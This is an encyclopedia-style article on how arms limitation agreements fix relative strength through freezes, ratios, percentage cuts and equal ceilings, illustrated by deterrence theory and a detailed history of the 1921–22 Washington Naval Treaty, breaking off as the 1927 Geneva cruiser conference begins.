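# Parity, ratios and equal ceilings in arms limitation agreements

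## How a treaty can fix relative strength

An arms limitation agreement caps the armed forces of its members without abolishing them, for example by limiting the tonnage of a fleet, the missile launchers a country deploys or the warheads on its missiles. Disarmament goes further and eliminates a weapon, or armed forces as a whole. Governments that limit a weapon must decide how strong each should be relative to the others, a question that does not arise when they abolish it, because they all end up with none. The naval powers had to settle that question in Washington in 1921 and 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union took it up for nuclear missiles in 1969, and since 2023 several writers have applied it to the computing power used to train AI models.

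The goal negotiators name most often is parity, or approximate equality of strength by a stated measure. The choice of measure matters as much as the equality, because two fleets with the same number of ships may differ widely in guns.

### When relative numbers matter

In a battle between fleets, a modest lead in numbers can decide everything. Suppose that 150 identical ships meet 100, that every ship still afloat can fire at any enemy ship, and that all of them do damage at the same rate. Let A and B stand for the ships each side has left. Each fleet then shrinks in proportion to the size of the other:

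dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

A² − B² therefore stays constant throughout the fight. When the last of the 100 ships sinks, the larger fleet still has √(150² − 100²), or about 112 ships, so it has lost about a quarter of its strength. Military analysts call this Lanchester's square law. Real battles depart from it because gunnery, armour and weather also matter and some ships never come within range, but it shows why an admiral would care a great deal about the difference between 100 ships and 120.

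The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), a chapter of *The Absolute Weapon*, that the atomic bomb had broken this link between numbers and victory. An aggressor that must expect retaliation gains little by destroying its opponent's cities some hours or days before it loses its own. Even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the losses. Retaliation does not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or a belief in a good chance, is enough to deter. On this reasoning, it matters relatively little which side has more bombs. A state needs enough weapons to do intolerable damage after being attacked, a standard strategists call sufficiency. By 1960 both superpowers seemed to have passed it. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the US President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote in the foreword to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*,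 that each already owned enough nuclear explosives to kill the other several times over.

Brodie's book claims that it makes no difference whether one side has 2,000 bombs or 6,000. A critic at the Hoover Institution replies that this is true only if neither side can reduce the other's stock. Albert Wohlstetter made the same point about small forces in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for the American defence research institute RAND. Many people supposed that ten hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. Wohlstetter wrote that they were assuming all ten would arrive, when bombers at ten separate and heavily sheltered bases would have a poor chance of surviving a large surprise attack. Brodie had seen this difficulty himself, and wanted the retaliatory force dispersed over many remote reservations, with its bombs and their carriers underground.

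Numbers still matter with nuclear weapons, but for a different reason than they do at sea. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) compared the nuclear balance to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, but the one who fired first might well survive, so both had a reason to fire first, even if they were equally armed. In Schelling's account, a balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to hit back.

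### Five ways to settle the relation

Take two states and one weapon. State A has 150 units and state B has 100.

Under a freeze, each party keeps what it has on a given date and adds nothing. A ratio is a fixed proportion between the totals the parties may have, such as 3:2. It can differ from the existing proportion. A ratio alone does not set the totals, so the negotiators must also choose a number for one of the parties. In an equal percentage cut, each party gives up the same share of its force. An equal ceiling is the same maximum for every party, whether or not each builds up to it.

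| Rule | A may have | B may have | Effect on existing forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 150 | 100 | None |
| Ratio of 3:2, with A at 120 | 120 | 80 | A gives up 30, B gives up 20 |
| Ratio of 5:4, with A at 125 | 125 | 100 | A gives up 25, B nothing |
| Cut of 40% | 90 | 60 | A gives up 60, B gives up 40 |
| Ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | A gives up 50, B nothing |
| Ceiling of 120 | 120 | 120 | A gives up 30, B may add 20 |

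Both governments can call almost any of these unfair, with some justification. B can object that a freeze makes its inferiority legally binding. A 40% cut requires A to scrap more weapons than B but still leaves B with two-thirds of A's force, as before. A can object that an equal ceiling of 100 takes away 50 weapons it has already paid for, in return for only B's promise not to grow.

An equal ceiling also does not necessarily reduce the combined force. The two states hold 250 units between them. A ceiling of 120 each permits 240, so the total could fall by as little as 10 if B builds up to its limit. A ceiling of 130 each would permit 260, which is 10 more than they hold now.

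The remaining method is a bargain over offsetting asymmetries, in which the parties trade one side's advantage in one category of weapon for the other's advantage in another. Say that A has 150 missiles and 40 bombers while B has 100 missiles and 90 bombers. They could leave both leads alone, or A could give up some of its lead in missiles if B gives up some of its lead in bombers. Each side has 190 weapons in total, but that is parity only if a bomber is worth as much as a missile. The two governments may not need to agree on that. If A fears B's bombers more than it values its own extra missiles, and B fears A's missiles more than it values its own extra bombers, both gain from the trade even if they disagree about how many missiles a bomber is worth.

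### The four choices in every agreement

Whichever method they prefer, negotiators have to choose a unit of account, a baseline, a permitted relation and a rule for change over time. The permitted relation, which is one of the five methods above or a mixture of them, gets the most public attention, but the other three choices can reverse its meaning.

The unit of account is the thing the parties count, such as tons, launchers, warheads or chips. Suppose that each of A's 150 missiles carries one warhead and each of B's 100 carries three. A has more missiles, but B has twice as many warheads. A simple count also does not show how much of a force would survive an attack. Schelling observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving one. Some qualities are hidden from the other side, such as the number of warheads inside a missile's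 nose. In such cases the parties may adopt a counting rule, a convention that assigns a number to each weapon.

The baseline is the date and method the parties use to measure each side's starting strength. Suppose A has 150 units and B has 100, with 30 more under construction. B's negotiators will want to include those 30, which would change the starting ratio from 150:100 to 150:130. A baseline date in the future is worse, because it gives both parties a reason to build. If A expects a 40% cut from next year's total and adds 50 units in the meantime, it will end with 120 units instead of 90. An equal ceiling removes this incentive because the maximum does not depend on what either party had before, but the parties still need an accurate count to know how much A must scrap.

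The rule for change over time covers how long the limits last, whether a party may replace an old unit with a better one, what happens when somebody invents a weapon that fits none of the categories, and how much notice a party must give before it leaves. The notice requirement addresses the danger of breakout, a rapid build-up by a party that leaves or breaks the agreement. Suppose A and B each have 100 units, but A's factories can make 10 units a year and B's can make 50. A year after the treaty ends, A can have 110 units and B 150. An agreement that counts only finished weapons does nothing about this difference in production capacity.

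### Hidden units at low totals

No party can be sure that it has found everything the other side possesses, and a hidden stock of a given size matters more when the limit is lower. If B holds the 100 units it is allowed and conceals 20 more, it is 20% stronger than A believes. If the limit is 20, the same 20 hidden units make B twice as strong as A believes.

With nuclear missiles the effect is stronger than the percentages suggest, because the larger the permitted force, the more times over an attacker must outnumber it. In an example from Schelling, a defender wants to have 100 missiles left after a surprise attack, which it thinks is enough to punish the attacker. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, so a volley of one missile per target halves the defending force on average. To reduce N missiles to 100, the attacker must therefore fire about N × log₂(N/100).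 It needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800.

Hidden missiles matter more under low limits, because the victim has fewer missiles to spare after an attack. If each side is limited to 200 missiles, an attacker that keeps to the treaty leaves its victim 100 on average, which is barely enough. If the attacker has hidden 20 more and fires all 220, it leaves 95. With equal limits of 800, 20 hidden missiles also destroy only five extra targets, but the victim keeps 395, so the attacker gains nothing that would tempt a sane government.

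By the same arithmetic, equal percentage cuts can change how safe two forces are even though the ratio between them stays the same. If A fires all of its 150 missiles at B's 100, on Schelling's assumptions, about 37 of B's survive. After a 40% cut on both sides, A fires 90 at 60, and about 22 survive. The ratio is 3:2 in both cases, but if B thinks it needs 30 survivors to deter an attack, it no longer has enough after the cut.

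Schelling called the missile duel too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races over disarmament. It assumes that each missile can hit only one target and that the attacker fires everything at once without seeing which targets are already gone. Both assumptions favour large numbers, and a single missile that could destroy several others would change the result. The example does show that fewer weapons are not automatically safer, and that inspection has to become more exact as totals come down. A ceiling in the hundreds can survive some error, but Brodie had concluded in 1946 that a total ban on atomic bombs would need safeguards that were practically 100% effective. If one government cheated unnoticed, it would hold a concealed monopoly, which he thought one of the most disastrous situations imaginable for world peace.

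### Why some numbers attract agreement

Both parties would prefer a wide range of terms to no treaty at all. A and B might each accept any ratio from 150:100 to 100:100 if the alternative were an arms race. Each government knows that the other would give way a little further to save the talks, so neither has a reason to choose one ratio in the range over the next. Schelling argued that bargainers solve this problem by settling on a focal point, an outcome conspicuous enough that each expects the other to expect it.

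He tested the idea with games in which two people had to coordinate without speaking. In one, each player claimed part of $100, and both got nothing if their claims totaled more than that. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another game, one player received a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Each could leave the sheet alone or change it. If exactly one X remained at the end, its holder won $3 and the other player $2; otherwise neither won anything. Most players left their sheets alone, including 18 of the 22 who held the X and 14 of the 19 who held the blank, even though this gave the blank-sheet holders the smaller prize. Most people thus settled on equal shares in the first game and on the existing arrangement in the second.

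A third game closely resembles the case of A and B. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must split a $25 tax between them, again without conferring. Logically this is the same problem as dividing any fixed sum, and an even split would be $12.50 each. Yet 5 of the 6 players with the higher income, and 7 of the 10 with the lower, divided the tax in proportion to income, with the higher earner paying $15 and the lower $10. When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits, the incomes no longer stood out, and most players chose an even split.

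These were informal trials with a few dozen people at most, and arms negotiators can talk to one another for years. Schelling thought that the pull persists in open bargaining, though more weakly. He noted that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares, in shares proportional to some common magnitude, or in whatever the parties agreed last time. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* restates a more formal argument for this. If talks have a fixed deadline, there is a last moment at which each side must commit itself without hearing the other's answer, and the parties are then back in the silent game. An outcome that would stand out there should also stand out in the talks. The paper also notes that an equal split may be especially prominent when the sum to be divided is fixed. The total in an arms agreement is not fixed, which leaves more room for rival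 candidates.

A focal point also gives a negotiator a place to stop conceding. In Schelling's example, a bargainer who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold there, but one who retreats to 49% looks as if he will keep retreating. This makes equal ceilings and freezes at current force levels attractive. A limit of 118 to 103 may suit both parties better than an equal ceiling or a freeze, but neither party could explain why it should not be 117 to 104.

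A conspicuous outcome need not be fair. Schelling wrote that even a 50–50 split is arbitrary, and that much of a bargainer's skill lies in deciding, before formal talks open, which facts the talks will consider. It therefore helps a government with the larger force to start from a careful count of existing weapons, and one with the smaller force to start from the equal right of states to security. The Washington treaty's 5:5:3 ratio came out of a conference that started from the existing battle fleets, while SALT II, half a century later, set equal ceilings.

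## Washington, 1921–22: a ratio drawn from existing battle fleets

In 1916 the United States set out to reach parity with Britain by building ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which carried a battleship's guns but gave up armour for speed. Naval officers called both types capital ships and judged a navy mainly by how many it had. After the First World War some Americans wanted to go well past parity. Japan was working towards an "8-8 fleet" of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain would once have outbuilt both rivals, as it had outbuilt Germany a decade earlier, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). It still planned four more battlecruisers of over 40,000 tons each.

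The naval race strained Japan's finances most. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), by an unnamed American, put Japan's naval spending at nearly half of its national revenue, against less than a tenth of federal revenue in the United States. President Warren Harding meant to use that difference. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, he planned to talk sweetly to the other naval powers at first and, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!"

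### The proposal of 12 November 1921

Harding invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in Washington. His Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks on 12 November 1921 with a plan that named the individual ships each navy should destroy. The Senate published the plan and the opening speeches as Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Hughes reminded the delegates that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions urging governments to study arms limitation. He thought that rules about how to compete would also fail, because one country's building programme always led to another's, and that the building itself had to stop.

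He applied four principles:

1. Every capital-ship programme, under way or planned, should end.
2. The powers should also scrap some of their older ships.
3. The limits should have regard to the existing strength of each navy.
4. Capital-ship tonnage should serve as the measure of strength, and each power should have other warships in proportion to it.

Hughes also asked for a "naval holiday" of at least ten years in which no one would start building a capital ship. His plan set out detailed terms only for the United States, Britain and Japan. The war had disrupted the French and Italian navies, so he put off their share until later in the conference.

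The table gives approximate tonnages under the plan. The last column uses the tonnage each unfinished ship would have had on completion.

| | Finished ships to keep | Older ships to scrap | Unfinished ships to scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 600,000 | 411,000 | 172,000 |
| United States | 500,000 | 228,000 | 618,000 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 160,000 | 289,000 |

Japan would also drop eight ships it had not begun. Britain would at first keep more than the United States, since it had stopped building earlier and had fewer new ships. Once old ships came up for replacement, the limits would be 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. Writers at the time often called it 10:10:6.

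### Existing strength as the baseline

Hughes based the ratio on existing strength, which the delegates could at least count. He decided against asking each government how large a navy it needed because nobody could settle such claims. Britain had an empire to police, the United States had two oceans and Japan had the Western Pacific, so each could have made a good case. In his speech he said that one nation is as free to compete as another, and that each may find grounds for what it does. When the Japanese asked for a larger share, he answered in a telegram now among the records of the U.S. State Department that arguing from "general assumptions of national needs" would mean going back to competitive building.

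The negotiators still had to agree on what to count. The American count included ships under construction in proportion to the work done on them, so a ship 50% complete counted as half a ship of her size, according to a November 1921 press report (*Armaments*, Papers Past). A half-built battleship would be useless in a war that started immediately but could be finished for one two years away, so partial credit was a compromise between ignoring it and counting it as a whole ship. Partial credit also gave some recognition to money already spent. The United States had spent over $330 million on the 15 unfinished ships it was offering to destroy, and it would have received no credit for them if only finished ships counted.

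Japan's delegation calculated the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan as 147 : 100 : 70.5, according to Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021). Hughes wrote in his telegram that, with unfinished ships included, Japan's share was nearer 10–5 than 10–6, so his offer of 10–6 was liberal.

Both claims are plausible, depending on how the tonnage is counted. The next table counts the tonnages in Hughes's plan in five ways, with the United States set at 100 each time. The *Mutsu*, in the first two rows, was a new Japanese battleship of 33,800 tons. Hughes listed it as unfinished, but the Japanese said it was already in service.

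| Ships counted | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 139 | 100 | 68 |
| All finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 139 | 100 | 63 |
| Only the finished ships Hughes meant to keep | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Those, plus unfinished ships at half their tonnage | 85 | 100 | 55 |
| Those, plus unfinished ships at full tonnage | 69 | 100 | 53 |

The first row is close to the Japanese figures, which suggests that the delegation was counting finished ships, including old ones. The last two rows fit the American claim. The sums are rough because Britain had already scrapped some of the older ships in the plan and had barely started its four new battlecruisers, so its share under the half-tonnage rule would be closer to 74 than 85.

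Britain's position depends even more than Japan's on which ships are counted. It was well ahead of the United States if only finished ships count, but behind if all unfinished ships are included. Hughes offered Britain equality, which fell between these two results, and the British accepted the main lines of his plan. Nakatani thinks a continued race would have been worse for Britain, because the Royal Navy could only have come third.

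Existing strength was therefore a less neutral basis for the ratio than it sounded, because counting unfinished ships favoured the country that had most recently started to build on a large scale, the United States. In *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade (1966) argues that Congress would probably have refused to pay for the whole 1916 fleet. If so, the United States won parity with Britain partly by giving up ships it would not have completed.

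A ratio based on expected future construction would have been much harsher on Japan. Naval Gazing puts Japan's economy at 18% the size of America's, yet Japan received 60% of the American tonnage. Given the difference in shipyards and budgets, Japan's share would probably have fallen year after year in an unlimited race. Japan therefore benefited from a count that stopped in 1921, although its delegates objected to counting unfinished ships.

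Hughes also gave countries no time to improve their starting positions. Under his plan, each could finish the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that its shipyards had begun by 11 November 1921, the day before he spoke.

Nakatani describes the opening offer as an "anchor" that set the standard for all the conference's work on naval questions. Hughes had presented the ratio as a count of existing fleets, so a delegation that wanted a different ratio had to dispute the count or justify an exception for its country. The American delegation warned that if one power's ratio rose, the others would ask for more too.

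### Tonnage as a measure of fighting power

A ship's displacement is its weight, which equals the weight of the water it pushes aside. Hughes told the conference that American naval experts considered capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of navies' relative strength, because the number of smaller warships ought to bear a reasonable relation to it. This view followed from how navies expected to fight. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* notes that people generally assumed navies existed to fight decisive battles between large ships and to raid commerce. If one great battle would decide a war, it made sense to measure the ships that would fight in it.

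Tonnage was simple and the delegates could add it up, but it took no account of what a ship did with its weight. Rockwell and Heffernan, in *Professional Notes*, a digest of the naval press from late 1922, include a comparison of the British battlecruiser *Hood* with the American battleship *Massachusetts*, which the United States had begun and then cancelled. The two were within 5% of each other in tonnage:

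| | *Hood* | *Massachusetts* |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 41,200 tons | 43,200 tons |
| Main guns | eight 15-inch | twelve 16-inch |
| Main armour | 12 inches | 16 inches |
| Speed | about 32 knots | 23 knots |

Engines made up a very large part of the *Hood*'s weight. Whether it was the better ship depends on whether the captain needs to catch an enemy or outfight one, but a tonnage ratio counts its weight the same in either case.

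In the same digest, American officers complain that equal tonnage had not given them an equal fleet. The officers expected Britain to have 15 ships with guns larger than 14 inches, and the United States three, once both countries had completed the new ships the treaty allowed. Each of the two new British battleships would fire a broadside of nearly 20,000 pounds, compared with 16,800 pounds for the newest American ships.

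The treaty narrowed such differences by limiting individual ships as well as total tonnage. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The parties could rebuild existing ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each. They could not thicken the side armour or change the main guns, with a few exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. These figures and those below come from the treaty's text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

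The delegates also had to agree on how to measure tonnage, since a warship weighs much more with full fuel tanks than with empty ones. The British battlecruiser *Renown* displaced 26,500 tons by its normal rating and 32,000 fully loaded. *Naval Gazing* explains that the obvious solution was to include some fraction of a ship's fuel and stores. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed more fuel than an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted toward the limit, a 35,000-ton American ship would have less weight left for guns and armour.

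The negotiators agreed to measure ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and supplies aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Because fuel did not count, the definition favoured countries that needed long range. It applied only to ships completed afterwards. Finished ships kept the displacement figures their own navies had given them, so the fleets the treaty compared in 1922 had been measured by different national methods.

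### Why Japan asked for seven-tenths

Japanese naval planners wanted a fleet at least 70% the size of the American one and thought 60% was too small to win a war in the Western Pacific. According to the online article *Washington Naval Treaty* (2019), a weak source on its own, they expected to fight the American Pacific Fleet first and then the Atlantic Fleet when it arrived. They calculated that a 7:5 advantage in the first battle would leave them strong enough to win the second.

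Lanchester's square law, introduced in the previous section, shows why a difference of one-tenth could matter so much. This is only an illustration, and there is no evidence that the planners used the formula. Suppose the American fleet has 10 equal units and fights in two halves of 5. The number of Japanese units left after the first battle is:

- with 7 units: √(7² − 5²) = √24, or about 4.9
- with 6 units: √(6² − 5²) = √11, or about 3.3

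A Japanese fleet that starts with 7 units then meets the second American half with 4.9 against 5, which is nearly an even fight. One that starts with 6 has 3.3 left and loses the second battle, leaving the Americans with about 3.7 of that half's 5 units. The fleet breaks even when the square of its starting strength equals 5² + 5², which gives √50, or about 7.07 units. On these assumptions, a navy needs almost 71% of its opponent's strength to fight the two halves in turn to a draw.

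The extra tenth decides the war if the American fleet arrives in two equal parts, but the result depends heavily on how the Americans divide their ships. If they split 6 and 4, Japan needs 7.2 units to break even, and if they split 7 and 3 it needs 7.6. If all ten fight together, the extra tenth makes little difference. Japan loses either way, and the Americans finish with about 7.1 units against 7 Japanese units and 8 against 6.

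Nakatani writes that the US Navy's assessment was basically the same as the Japanese one, which is why the American delegation wanted a 40% margin over Japan. That made a compromise on the ratio very difficult. If both navies believed Japan could win with 70% of American strength and would lose with 60%, any ratio that reassured one would alarm the other, and 65% might have satisfied neither.

### The *Mutsu* and the final totals

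The first concession to Japan concerned its newest ship, the *Mutsu*, which Hughes's plan listed for scrapping. The plan would have left each of the three powers with a single capital ship designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the main clash between the British and German fleets. Britain would have kept the *Hood*, the United States the *Maryland* and Japan the *Nagato*. The Japanese pointed out that the *Mutsu* had entered service a few weeks earlier, so it was no longer under construction. Schoolchildren had given much of the money to build it, and scrapping it would have been very unpopular in Japan.

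The *Mutsu* dispute was about the baseline: whether one ship had been complete on the day of the count. It took three changes to settle it while keeping the ratio roughly intact:

- Japan kept the *Mutsu* (33,800 tons) and gave up the older *Settsu* (20,800 tons).
- The United States completed the *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, at 32,600 tons each, and gave up the *Delaware* and *North Dakota*, at 20,000 each.
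- Britain, which had no battleship under construction that it could finish, received permission to build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each. When they were ready it would scrap four older ships totalling 91,500 tons.

Because Japan wanted to save one ship, the powers allowed four others that Hughes's plan would have ruled out. The count of newest ships was now three each for Britain and the United States and two for Japan. In that class, Japan had 67% of the American number throughout the holiday, close to the share it had requested for the whole fleet.

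The deal also raised the long-run limits, and some later accounts confuse the proposed limits with the final ones. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), for example, gives the proposed figures of 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan as the treaty's terms. The second column below shows the totals set by Article IV of the treaty.

| | Long-run limit on capital ships (tons) | Equal to ships of 35,000 tons | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
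|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 525,850 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 558,950 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 301,320 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | about 217,700 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | about 179,900 | 60,000 |

The fourth column includes the new American and British ships and leaves out the old ones they replaced. Every figure in the second column is a multiple of 35,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed for a single ship, so the limits equal 15, 15, 9, 5 and 5 battleships of that size. The ratio is exact only for these future fleets. Among the ships the three main powers kept, it was about 106 : 100 : 57.

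In *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Michael Krepon compares the tonnage each country offered to give up with what it gave up in the end. The American total fell from 846,000 tons to 771,000 and the Japanese from 449,000 to 415,000, while the British total rose slightly, from 583,000 to 591,000. Many of the ships had little value, and most of the real sacrifice was in the unfinished ones. The American writer of 1922 thought that almost none of the old ships could fight in a modern battle fleet, and claimed to know that some American naval authorities had wanted to get rid of 15 of the 17 old American ships for years.

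### How Japan came to accept 60%

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's chief delegate, was also navy minister, which left him unusually well placed to overrule other officers. He accepted the American ratio over vigorous protests from the naval officers in his delegation. According to Nakatani, he did so for the sake of good relations with the United States and because of the state of Japan's finances. In return he obtained Article XIX, in which the three main powers promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the Western Pacific.

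A popular story adds that American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to. Naval Gazing agreed with a reader who told a version of it, but neither cited a document, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, it would help explain why Hughes refused to go above 60%, but not where the figure came from, since he had announced it on the first day and defended it using the count of ships.

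Japan accepted a lower ratio in exchange for a ban on bases, so each side kept an advantage that offset the other's. The Americans kept their lead in battleships, and the Japanese kept the advantage of fighting near home. The two governments did not have to agree on how much battleship tonnage a base on Guam was worth.

Article XIX froze the defences of the places it covered as they stood when the treaty was signed. The parties could repair and replace worn-out equipment there, but could not add fortifications, naval bases or repair facilities, or strengthen coast defences. For the United States, the freeze covered Guam and the Philippines, but not Hawaii, Alaska apart from the Aleutian Islands, or the islands near the American coast and the Panama Canal. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and its Pacific islands east of 110° east longitude, except those of Australia and New Zealand and those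 near the Canadian coast. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could still build a base there. Japan accepted the same freeze on the Kurile, Bonin and Ryukyu islands, Taiwan and some smaller groups. The clause did not cover Japan's home islands, where it had large naval bases.

### The American objection

The 1922 writer thought this clause mattered far more than the ratio because of the distances involved. Hawaii is about 2,100 miles from San Francisco, Guam is 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, and Manila is 1,500 miles beyond Guam. He thought that without a base in the Far East, the American battle fleet would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, whatever its size, just as a gun of any size is harmless at twice its range. Japan's main bases were less than 1,400 miles from both Guam and the Philippines.

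He expected that if war began, Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks, and the United States would need about three years to win back a base. He therefore denied that the treaty set a 5:3 ratio in the Far East. In his view, it virtually disarmed the United States there while Japan remained heavily armed.

Under the square law, ten units beat six and have eight left, but only if all ten can reach the battle. If only five can, the six win. The ratio of total fleets applies to a battle only when both sides can bring all their ships, and Article XIX made that harder for the United States.

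He is less convincing when he claims that Japan had planned all this from the start, and that the argument over 60 or 70% was "merely a cloud of dust" to hide its real objective. If the ratio had been a pretence, Kato would not have had to stifle protests from officers in his own delegation. Japan probably wanted both the 70% ratio and the limits on bases, could not get the ratio, and settled for the limits.

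Andrade replies to the naval critics that Congress would probably not have paid for strong Pacific bases either. This weakens their objection but doesn't remove it, because the United States could have used the threat of fortifying Guam against Japan even if it never spent the money, and it gave that up for the life of the treaty. However, the critics compared the treaty with a well-defended Guam, when the realistic alternative may have been a poorly defended Guam and an unlimited Japanese fleet.

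The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, thought the treaty secured the home territories of both the United States and Japan. With 40% fewer capital ships and carriers than the United States, Japan was unlikely to succeed in an invasion of the eastern Pacific. The ban on fortifications made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult, and so gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". The bargain worked rather well if the aim was to make it hard for either navy to attack the other at home. It was worse for the Philippines and China, which depended on Japan keeping its conference promises to respect other countries' islands and China's territory.

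### France and Italy

France and Italy received 175,000 tons each, a third of the American and British limit. Britain needed them in the treaty so that it would not be the only European power with a limit on its fleet. France and Italy could begin replacing ships in 1927, earlier than the other three, but neither did so during the holiday.

Equality with Italy was awkward for France, whose fleet had to cover two coasts separated by Spain and Portugal. Italy could more easily concentrate its fleet in the Mediterranean, so equal tonnage gave it a potential advantage. France had come to Washington chiefly to prevent any limit on its army, which it considered its protection against Germany.

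When France ratified the treaty in August 1923, its representative declared that the tonnage ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ship. France did not want the ratios to be read as a ranking of nations, or a share worked out for battleships to become the rule for its cruisers and submarines.

### What stayed unlimited

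Hughes had wanted the 5:5:3 ratio to apply to almost all warships. Under his plan, the United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and Japan would have had 270,000, 54,000 and 48,000 tons. Of these limits, only those on carriers survived, at more than one and a half times the tonnage he had suggested. Most carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, though each power could have two of up to 33,000. No carrier could have guns larger than 8 inches, a rule meant to stop powers from adding flight decks to battleships and counting them as carriers.

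Proposed limits on the other types failed because navies valued them differently. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, which had nearly starved it during the war. The French prime minister, Aristide Briand, called them "the arm of the weak", and France opposed a ban. Britain would not accept limits on cruisers while other countries could build as many submarines as they liked, according to the New Zealand delegate's official report, held by the National Library of New Zealand. The British also thought they needed 70 cruisers to patrol the empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted them to have, according to Naval Gazing.

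The treaty let the powers build any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Navies soon began to design cruisers up to both limits, and the competition over them took up the next two naval conferences. The ten-year holiday covered only capital ships, and building of those did largely stop, so Krepon's description of the holiday as a fiction is too strong. But the treaty gave navies a reason to spend the money on other types of warship.

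The treaty also set no limit on aircraft. Hughes's plan had proposed none because manufacturers could easily adapt certain commercial aircraft for naval use, and the conference found no way to count military aircraft without also counting civilian ones. The New Zealand report regretted that the treaty restricted the battleship but not its most formidable future enemy.

### Checking, and leaving

The treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a new capital ship or carrier, and to report its displacement, length, width and draught. The rules for destroying ships were more detailed. A government could sink a ship, break it up or turn it into a target, and had to make it unfit for war within six months of the treaty's entry into force and finish the process within 18. The parties also promised not to sell or give their warships to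 other navies, and not to build ships above the treaty's size limits for countries outside it. A battleship is hard to hide and takes years to build, so these rules were probably enough to reveal a forbidden one. They were less suited to detecting a permitted ship that was heavier than its government reported.

Apart from the exceptions already described, countries could not begin building new capital ships until ten years after Hughes's speech. Each would then gradually replace ships that had reached 20 years old. Under the treaty's timetable, the last replacements would enter service in 1942, and the ratio would not be exactly 5:5:3 until then.

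The treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice that it wanted to leave. A government that wanted to end it in 1936 had to give notice by the end of 1934. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they then had to meet within a year. The parties also agreed to confer eight years after the treaty came into force about changes in technology, or earlier if one of them thought new circumstances had affected its security. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations.

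The two years' notice required for withdrawal helped guard against a sudden build-up, because a battleship took longer than that to complete. But the right to withdraw made the ratio depend on the continued consent of Japan, the country that liked it least. Japan gave notice in December 1934, eight years before the fleets were due to match the numbers its delegates had accepted in Washington.

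## Geneva and London, 1927–30: parity between unlike cruisers

Cruisers were smaller than battleships and usually faster. Navies used them to scout for the battle fleet and to raid or protect merchant shipping. The Washington treaty had capped their size but not their number, so navies competed by building the largest type it allowed, of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. By 1927, according to the American magazine Time, the new type cost about $10 million, could make about 35 knots and had guns that each fired five shells a minute. Time counted 14 such ships for Britain, four for Japan, three for France and two for Italy. The United States had two, both unfinished.

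Older and smaller cruisers mostly carried guns of about 6 inches. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its diameter, so an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. But a 6-inch gun can fire faster, and a navy can afford more of the ships that carry it. It was therefore unclear whether a ton of one type of cruiser was worth a ton of the other, and the argument over their relative value lasted from 1927 to 1930.

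### The quarrel at Geneva

President Calvin Coolidge invited the Washington powers to a new conference to limit the smaller warships. France and Italy did not take part. Delegates from Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927 (dates from the State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

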